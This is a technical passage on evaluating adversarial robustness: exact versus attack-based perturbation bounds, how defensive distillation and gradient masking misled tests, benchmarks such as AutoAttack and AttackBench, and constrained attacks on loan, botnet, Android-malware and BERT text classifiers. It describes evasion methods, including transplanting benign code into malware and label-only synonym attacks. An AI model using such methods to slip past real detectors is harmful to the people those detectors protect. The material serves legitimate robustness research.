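On the smallest network, the attack's distance is only 4% too large, while the lower bound is less than half the true value. Without the exact column, a reader would know only that the true value lies between 0.032 and 0.081. On the CIFAR-10 network the bounds differ by a factor of about 20, and nobody knows which is further from the true value. Tighter versions of the same approach help only a little. On ten MNIST images, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports lower bounds 1.5 to 5 times smaller than PGD's upper bounds for networks with ordinary or adversarial training.

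Carlini and colleagues used the solver Reluplex to test Carlini and Wagner's attack on a small digit network with 72 hidden units. They started with the attack's distance as the upper bound and zero as the lower bound, then repeatedly used Reluplex to check whether a smaller perturbation existed, until the bounds were within 0.001 of each other. Under L-infinity, the solver finished 38 of 90 cases, and the exact solutions were on average 11.6% smaller than the attack's.

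Despite that average, the true minimum was in many cases 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's answer, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. Gradient descent found the true minimum after a small step towards it, but random steps made little difference. An attacker who restarts from random points and keeps getting the same distance therefore has only weak evidence that this distance is the smallest.

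### Bracketing an error rate

The same reasoning applies when the perturbation's size is capped. The worst-case error rate is then the share of test images that the network misclassifies under at least one allowed perturbation. An attack gives a lower bound on this rate, since each success exposes one vulnerable image, and a proof gives an upper bound.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) computed the exact rate for several MNIST networks. Their solver assigns a yes-or-no variable only to ReLUs that could be either on or off within the limit. Most ReLUs can't switch within a small limit. In one network with 48,064 ReLUs, only about 312 per image could switch. The table gives two of the exact results, with L-infinity limits.

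| Network and limit | Error with no attack | Error under PGD | Exact worst case | Earlier certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 15.41% |
| Trained for certified robustness, 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

PGD's result is within a percentage point of the true value on the first network. On the second, PGD fails to find an existing adversarial example for 9.76% of all test images, which is 43% of the images that the network classifies correctly but an attacker could change. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD is most likely to fail when an image's smallest adversarial perturbation is close to the allowed limit.

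### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation shows how badly a failed attack can mislead. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, who also designed JSMA, proposed it as a way to make any classifier harder to attack. It changes the softmax by dividing the logits by a temperature T before exponentiating them. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The method has four steps:

1. Train a network, the teacher, with a high temperature such as T = 100.
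2. Run the teacher on its training images and record the probabilities. A handwritten 7 might get 80% for "7" and 20% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same shape on these probabilities instead of the usual labels, again at T = 100.
4. Use the second network at T = 1.

The last step blocked the attacks. Since training divides the logits by 100, the network learns to make them about 100 times larger, and at T = 1 nothing shrinks them again. Logits of 10 and 0 give the second class a probability of about 0.00005, while logits of 1,000 and 0 give it about 10⁻⁴³⁴, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, along with the slope of the softmax. Carlini and Wagner measured the total size of the logits and found an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

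In the first tests on MNIST, the success rate of JSMA dropped from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Papernot and colleagues confirmed to Carlini and Wagner that they had used the version of JSMA that differentiates the probabilities. On a distilled network those derivatives are almost all zero, so JSMA cannot use the saliency map to rank pixels.

The logit version doesn't pass through the softmax, so it should avoid this problem. It failed in Carlini and Wagner's tests too, but Wiyatno and Xu later succeeded with it on every image. The defence therefore seems to have looked strong against JSMA because of the choice of layer, although this doesn't explain why the logit version failed for Carlini and Wagner.

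DeepFool and the penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues also failed because their gradients were zero. Dividing the logits by T before the softmax fixes the penalty method. The same change did not make FGSM work, and Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why.

Their own attacks succeeded on 100% of images. These attacks use the difference of logits, whose gradient does not shrink as the logits grow, and search for the constant c separately for each image. A change of scale therefore has little effect on them. The table gives the average distance for a random target class.

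| Images and distance | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0 | 16 | 19 |
| MNIST, L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, L0 | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is reasonable for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 distillation increased the L2 and L-infinity distances to the adversarial examples by about 80%. Even then, the largest change to any colour value averaged only about six of 255 steps. Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and average distance. Raising the temperature had stopped the older attacks without moving the decision boundary further away.

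They also broke the defence without using its gradients. They attacked an ordinary network, raising κ so that the network misclassified the image with high confidence, and then submitted the same image to the distilled network. At κ = 40, nearly all of these images transferred. Between two ordinary networks, κ = 20 was enough for the same result.

### A check with labels only

Brendel and colleagues tested the Boundary Attack on networks with and without distillation. With distillation, the attack's score, the median squared L2 distance per feature, rose from 3.6 × 10⁻³ to 4.2 × 10⁻³ on MNIST and from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ on CIFAR-10. They call the perturbation sizes "fairly similar", although the CIFAR-10 score more than doubled. In unsquared distance, the median perturbation was about 8% longer on MNIST and 52% longer on CIFAR-10.

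The Boundary Attack and Carlini and Wagner's attack work very differently, yet both needed noticeably larger perturbations on the distilled CIFAR-10 network. Distillation may have made that network slightly more robust. But both results are upper bounds on the smallest perturbation, so it is also possible that both attacks came less close to it on that network.

To prove that a defence works, the lower bound for the defended network must exceed the upper bound for the undefended one. Weng and colleagues' results allow this comparison for MNIST networks with three layers of 1,024 units. Distillation raised the certified L-infinity distance from 0.022 to 0.038, but this is well below the 0.148 at which an attack fooled an ordinary network of that size, so the comparison doesn't show whether distillation helped. With adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, the certified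 distance was 0.173. This exceeds 0.148, so the improvement should hold against any future attack, provided the two tests used comparable networks and images.

Carlini and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with exact distances. On the 35 cases that Reluplex could finish for both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, although the distance fell in 7 of them.

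### Gradient masking

Distillation is one example of gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner looked for others among defences newly accepted at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Carlini and colleagues report that the three broke seven defences, more than half of those accepted that year.

Defences can make gradients useless in several ways. Some include a step with no useful slope, such as rounding the pixels. An attacker can run that step normally on the forward pass and replace it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. Others add randomness, which the attacker can average out over many draws. Others make the gradients vanish, as distillation does. Brendel and colleagues mention a network whose gradients also vanish, because training pushes its units into the flat part of their response curve.

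A tester can also look for signs of masking. One-step attacks may beat attacks with many steps, or an attack that uses only labels may beat one that uses gradients. The clearest sign is an attack that still fails with no limit on the size of the change. With no limit, the attack could replace the image with a picture of something else, so any failure must come from the search.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, includes Square Attack for this reason. The other three attacks, FAB and two versions of APGD, use gradients, while Square Attack uses only class scores. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if the correct class's score falls relative to the others. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail, so a defence can't get a good result just by breaking the gradients. If Square Attack fools many images that the others missed,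 gradient masking is the likely cause.

Square Attack still depends on scores that change when the image changes slightly. Brendel and colleagues note that many training methods create a plateau around each image where the scores hardly move, which can hinder score-based attacks as well. The Boundary Attack would be unaffected, but it needs about a million queries per photograph, far too many for routine testing.

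### AttackBench

The exact smallest perturbation is unknown for most networks, so *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compares each attack with the best result that any attack has found. It tests 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, all untargeted, on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks. The software counts each attack's forward and backward passes, stops the attack at 2,000 per image and keeps the smallest adversarial perturbation found by then.

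For each image, they take the smallest distance that any attack found. They then plot the share of images still correctly classified at each limit, once for the attack under test and once for these best distances. If A is the area under the attack's curve, A\* the area under the best curve, ρ the network's ordinary accuracy and ε₀ the limit at which the best curve reaches zero, then

optimality = (ρε₀ − A)/(ρε₀ − A\*).

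Suppose a network classifies three images correctly, with best distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and an attack finds 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Then ε₀ is 0.5, A is 0.367 and A\* is 0.333, which gives an optimality of 80%.

A few very robust images can inflate this score, so a high score doesn't guarantee that an attack is close to the best result on most images. For example, adding a fourth image on which both the attack and the best result reach a distance of 5.0 would raise the optimality to 98.6%, although the attack's other distances are unchanged.

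The table gives the leading attacks by average optimality.

| Distance | First on CIFAR-10 | Second on CIFAR-10 | First on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | σ-zero |
| L1 | PDPGD, a primal-dual method, 93.2% | APGD, 90.9% | APGD |
| L2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% | DDN |
| L-infinity | APGD with target classes, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | APGD with target classes |

No attack reached 100%, so even the highest-scoring attacks missed some smaller perturbations that another attack found. Designers of σ-zero, FMN and DDN helped build AttackBench. It also runs attacks with their default settings, which favours those that need little tuning.

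The choice of software often mattered more than the choice of attack. On CIFAR-10 under L1, the original APGD code scored 90.9%, while the ART library's version scored about 26%. ART starts from five random points instead of one, which uses up the budget before it can try smaller limits. On ImageNet under L2, the original code scored 36.2%, while another library's version, which uses a different default loss, scored 95.9%. Some versions of FAB and Carlini and Wagner's attack compute the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes instead of one.

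Cinà and colleagues report five programming errors and describe three, which cause crashes. For instance, the original code for BB crashes unless every image in the batch has a misclassified starting point. The Foolbox version of BB succeeded on only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images, with no limit on the size of the change. By the test for masking above, this low success rate reflects a fault in how the attack runs, not robustness.

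AttackBench also can't detect a weakness that all its attacks share. They all follow gradients, and Carlini and colleagues found small networks on which gradient descent repeatedly led away from the nearest adversarial example.

### Robustness figures in 2026

Published robustness figures are still upper bounds, which a different attack can lower. In 2026 tests by Scionis and colleagues, their combination of attacks cut AutoAttack's L2 figure for one ImageNet network from 20.3% to 16.8%, showing that about a sixth of the reported robustness did not exist. AutoAttack was still slightly stronger under L-infinity, so the most reliable figure comes from running both and counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack.

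The disagreements are much larger for label-only attacks. HopSkipJumpAttack did far worse in the 2026 tests by Liu and colleagues than its designers' own results suggest. AttackBench covers only gradient attacks, so it can't be used to tell which result better reflects the attack's strength.

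## What changes when the input is not an image?

Any list of pixel values between 0 and 1 is a picture, even if it looks like noise. Most other inputs have rules that a distance limit or a range for each feature doesn't capture, and a tiny change can break them. A malware author can usually add a permission to a program, but removing one may stop the program from working. In a table of web addresses, a host name can't be longer than the full address that contains it. A reworded film review still has to express the same opinion as the original.

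### A loan application as a constrained problem

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, attack models that accept or reject loan applications. Four of the features are the amount L, the interest rate R, the term T and the regular payment I. With a monthly rate and a term in months, the payment follows from the other three:

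I = L·R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1).

Let x be the original application and x′ the altered one. An applicant who wants approval with the smallest change solves

minimise D(x, x′)
subject to C(x′) = accept,
I′ = L′·R′(1 + R′)^T′ / ((1 + R′)^T′ − 1),
R′ = R, T′ = 36 or 60, and 1,000 ≤ L′ ≤ 40,000.

The limits on the term and the amount are invented. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of constraint, and the example includes all of them: a relationship between features (the payment formula), a feature the attacker can't change (the rate), a type (the term can take only two values) and a boundary (the range for the amount).

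A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months costs 332.14 a month. An ordinary attack might lower only the payment, to 300, but no loan with the other terms unchanged has that payment. To pay 300, the applicant would have to borrow about 9,032. Extending the term to 60 months would reduce the payment for the original loan to 222.44. The valid applications form a surface, and a step that changes each column independently almost always leaves it.

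The distance also has to account for units, because a change of 1 means one dollar in one column and one month in another. In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) divide each change by the range of its feature and use the largest result as the distance. They allow changes of up to 1/30 of the range, which would be 1,300 for the loan amount above.

### Finding valid changes to a table

Unconstrained attacks can fail completely on such data. The table gives results from the 2021 paper for neural networks that classify loans and network traffic, some of it from botnets (groups of hijacked computers). A data row is valid if it obeys the rules and stays within the distance limit.

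| Attack | Loans: valid | Loans: valid and misclassified | Botnet: valid | Botnet: valid and misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, then a solver | 2.43% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| C-PGD | 61.68% | 9.85% | 0% | 0% |
| MoEvA2 | 100% | 97.48% | 100% | 100% |

PGD would have had a 100% success rate on the botnet data if its outputs did not have to be valid. The solver searches for a valid row near each PGD output. It always found one on the botnet data, but the model then classified the repaired row correctly again.

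C-PGD turns each rule into a penalty and subtracts it from the loss that PGD maximises. For the loan, the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated payment and the payment the formula gives. For the web address, it is max(0, host length − address length), which is zero when the rule holds.

MoEvA2 uses evolutionary search instead of gradients, so it needs only probabilities from the model. It starts with many copies of the original row, mutates and recombines them, and selects for a low probability of the original class, a short distance from the original row and a low total penalty.

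The 2024 paper introduces CAPGD, which improves the gradient attack by repairing rows during the search. After each step, CAPGD recalculates any column that a formula determines. If a step lowers the loan to 9,000 and raises the payment to 340, the repair sets the payment to 298.93. A combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and uses the slower evolutionary search only on rows where CAPGD fails.

On the loan data, CAPGD cut one network's accuracy from 68.3% to 0.2%, counting only valid changes as successes. On the botnet data, which has 360 relationships between columns, it had no effect on any of five networks. Evolutionary search cut the accuracy of one of these five from 96.1% to zero, but two others stayed at 95.3%. Increasing the search to 1,000 iterations brought two more networks down to zero.

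Both papers assume that someone has written down the rules, whereas CaFA learns them from the data. It first takes gradient steps scaled to each feature's range, rounding integer features to whole numbers and changing each categorical feature as a unit. It then freezes the features least useful to the attack, as Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack does. Finally, a solver changes as few of the remaining values as it can to satisfy the learned rules.

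On a dataset of phishing pages, only 3.3% of the examples from plain PGD obeyed the learned rules. Adding a solver raised the share that was both valid and misclassified to 67.1%. CaFA makes small, sensible changes, so the solver has less to undo. It reached 77.7% before the solver ran and 87.6% afterwards.

These percentages are only as reliable as the rules, though. The 87.6% comes from a rule-learning method that, on a bank dataset, detected only 7.9% of the rows that Ben-Tov and colleagues had deliberately made impossible. A different set of rules detected 75.1% but rejected about 12% of genuine rows. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review, also warns that incomplete rules let invalid examples through and that badly specified ones can restrict the attack too much.

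### JSMA's idea applied to malware

The constraint is simpler for programs, because an attacker can usually avoid breaking a program by only adding to it. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) used this rule to adapt JSMA to Android malware in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*. Their dataset, DREBIN, describes 129,013 apps by 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether an app requests access to the camera. The average malicious app has 62 of these features.

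The attack may add up to 20 features, all in the app's manifest, a file that lists its components and permissions. At each step, it computes the slope of the "harmless" probability with respect to every permitted feature that the app lacks, then adds the feature with the largest slope. It repeats this until the label changes, and fails if no slope is positive or it reaches the limit first. Like the probability version of JSMA, it doesn't need to search pairs of features. The roughly 234,000 manifest features would make about 27 billion pairs.

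The table shows four of the networks that Grosse and colleagues attacked. The success rate covers malware that the network had detected before the attack.

| Units in each hidden layer | Malware in each training batch | Success | Average features added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 50% | 84.05% | 11.5 |
| 200 | 40% | 81.89% | 11.5 |
| 200, 200 | 30% | 63.08% | 14.5 |
| 200, 10 | 40% | 35.31% | 17.8 |

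The paper's text gives 50% as the lowest success rate, but three networks in its results fall below that. The average number of additions tends to rise as the success rate falls, so the average probably includes failed attempts that reached the limit.

Grosse and colleagues also tried a defence that trained the detector only on manifest features, which the attacker could change. This removed the features the attacker couldn't change, and the attack's success rate rose from about 62% to as much as 99%.

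*Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested the same attack with a limit of 25 changes and reported evasion rates of 33% on one dataset and 100% on another. But the share of malware the detectors missed rose only to 19% and 56%, so the evasion rates can't describe all the malware in the tests.

### Changing the vector or changing the program

The attacks so far change a list of features, but a real attacker has to change the object that the features describe. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains why this is a separate problem.

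Let z be a program and φ(z) its feature vector. A feature-space attack finds a change δ such that the detector accepts φ(z) + δ. The attacker then needs a program with those features, but φ usually has no inverse. Code that adds the desired features also needs parameters, class definitions and imported libraries, which may add features of their own. The new program therefore has the vector

φ(z′) = φ(z) + δ + η,

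where η contains the side effects. They don't follow the gradient, so they can help the attack or ruin it.

If no permitted change to the feature vector fools the detector, no permitted change to the program will either. But a change to the vector that does fool the detector may not correspond to any change the attacker can make to the program. It will if the attacker can make every permitted change to the features exactly. Images come close to meeting this condition because the attacker can set each pixel independently, apart from rounding.

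Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that an attack on real objects should specify:

- The changes the attacker can make, such as adding code but not deleting it.
- The behaviour that must stay the same, along with tests to check it.
- What makes the result look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The automatic clean-up it must survive, such as the removal of code that never runs.

Grosse and colleagues' additions keep the malware working, but a scanner could ignore any permissions that the app never uses. To avoid this, an attacker who adds the camera permission would also have to add code that uses the camera.

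Pierazzi and colleagues' attack finds a useful feature in a harmless app, extracts the code that produces it and all its dependencies, and transplants them into the malware. The attack evaded both DREBIN's linear classifier and a version hardened against such attacks, and took minutes per app on average.

CaFA also checked its feature vectors against real objects by taking 11 phishing pages from the web and trying to edit each page's code and address by hand to match the attack's output. At best, about 55% of the pages could be edited this way and evaded the detector, well below the 87.6% for vectors, though the two tests used different pages and rules. The learned rules brought no improvement over simply changing few features. Eleven pages is weak evidence, but the result gives a practical reason to minimise L0, since changing fewer features means fewer edits to the real object.

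### Label-only search on tables

Many models for tabular data are collections of decision trees, which compare features with thresholds. Their output is flat between thresholds and jumps at them, so it has no useful gradient. A label-only attack doesn't need one. It can also include validity in its yes-or-no test, accepting a row only if the model misclassifies it and the row satisfies all the rules.

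*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of attack on a tree-based CatBoost model trained to detect network intrusions. The aim was to make the model classify 737 records as harmless traffic. ZOO, which estimates gradients from scores, never succeeded, probably because its small changes to the input didn't cross any of the trees' thresholds.

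| Attack | Success without constraints | Success with constraints | Seconds, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 12.21% | 385 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 100% | 48.3% | 163 |
| A2PM, designed for tables | not applicable | 84.53% | 0.16 |

The 100% figures are almost meaningless. In one unconstrained run of HopSkipJumpAttack, columns that should contain only 0 or 1 held values as high as 247,739. The median distance from the original records was about 146 for both attacks, compared with a plausibility threshold of about 4.

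The constrained figures are also a poor guide to what label-only search can do, because the software enforced the rules only after each attack had finished. It rounded numbers and kept the largest value in each category, which could move a record back across the decision boundary. Silva and colleagues suggest enforcing the rules at every step instead.

For tabular data, only the Boundary Attack's Gaussian step has to be replaced, because it would almost never produce a valid row. The attacker could instead switch one category, change a number by a whole unit or copy a value from another record, then recalculate the dependent columns before sending the query.

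### Replacing words in a sentence

A sentence has no Gaussian step either, because there is no word halfway between "good" and "fine". Label-only attacks on text usually replace words with synonyms and measure the change by the share of words replaced, which is a form of L0. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, describe an attack of this kind for small query budgets:

1. Replace random words with synonyms until the label changes, then restore some of the original words while keeping the wrong label.
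2. Pick one of the changed positions at random and propose another synonym.
3. Score the candidate without querying the model. The score is higher if changes at that position have often appeared in successful texts, and if the candidate is fluent, close in meaning to the original and has few changed words.
4. Accept or reject the candidate at random, with better odds for a better score. Query the model only if the candidate is accepted.
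5. If the label is wrong, try to restore more original words and save the best text so far.

Unlike the Boundary Attack, LBA filters its proposals before querying the model, and it can move to a text that the model labels correctly and continue from there. This makes it less likely to get stuck with a poor choice of words.

The table compares results against BERT, a language model widely used for classification, with those of HQA-Attack, the label-only attack that Liu (2024) introduced. Both attacks use the same procedure to start from random substitutions, then put original words back. They have the same success rate.

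| Reviews | Queries allowed | Success | Words changed, LBA | Words changed, HQA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, about 20 words | 50 | 90.7% | 14.0% | 25.2% |
| Short, about 20 words | 150 | 94.6% | 12.1% | 14.4% |
| Long, about 215 words | 400 | 87.3% | 4.2% | 17.9% |
| Long, about 215 words | 1,000 | 93.3% | 3.7% | 10.1% |

LBA changes about three words in a short review and nine in a long one. Its query budgets are small by earlier standards. *TextHacker* (2022) counts anything up to 2,000 queries as limited. For language models, gradient-guided token search uses derivatives to shortlist replacements for tokens (short pieces of text), then tests those replacements directly.

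It is much less certain that the sentences keep their meaning. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to judge the sentiment of 50 altered reviews from each set, made with 100 queries for short reviews and 700 for long ones. The volunteers gave the original answer for 90.6% of the long reviews but only 70.4% of the short ones, where guessing would score about 50%. Some of the short reviews had probably changed meaning, in which case the model's new label was not a mistake. We can't tell how many had changed, because the study doesn't report how well the volunteers did on unaltered reviews.
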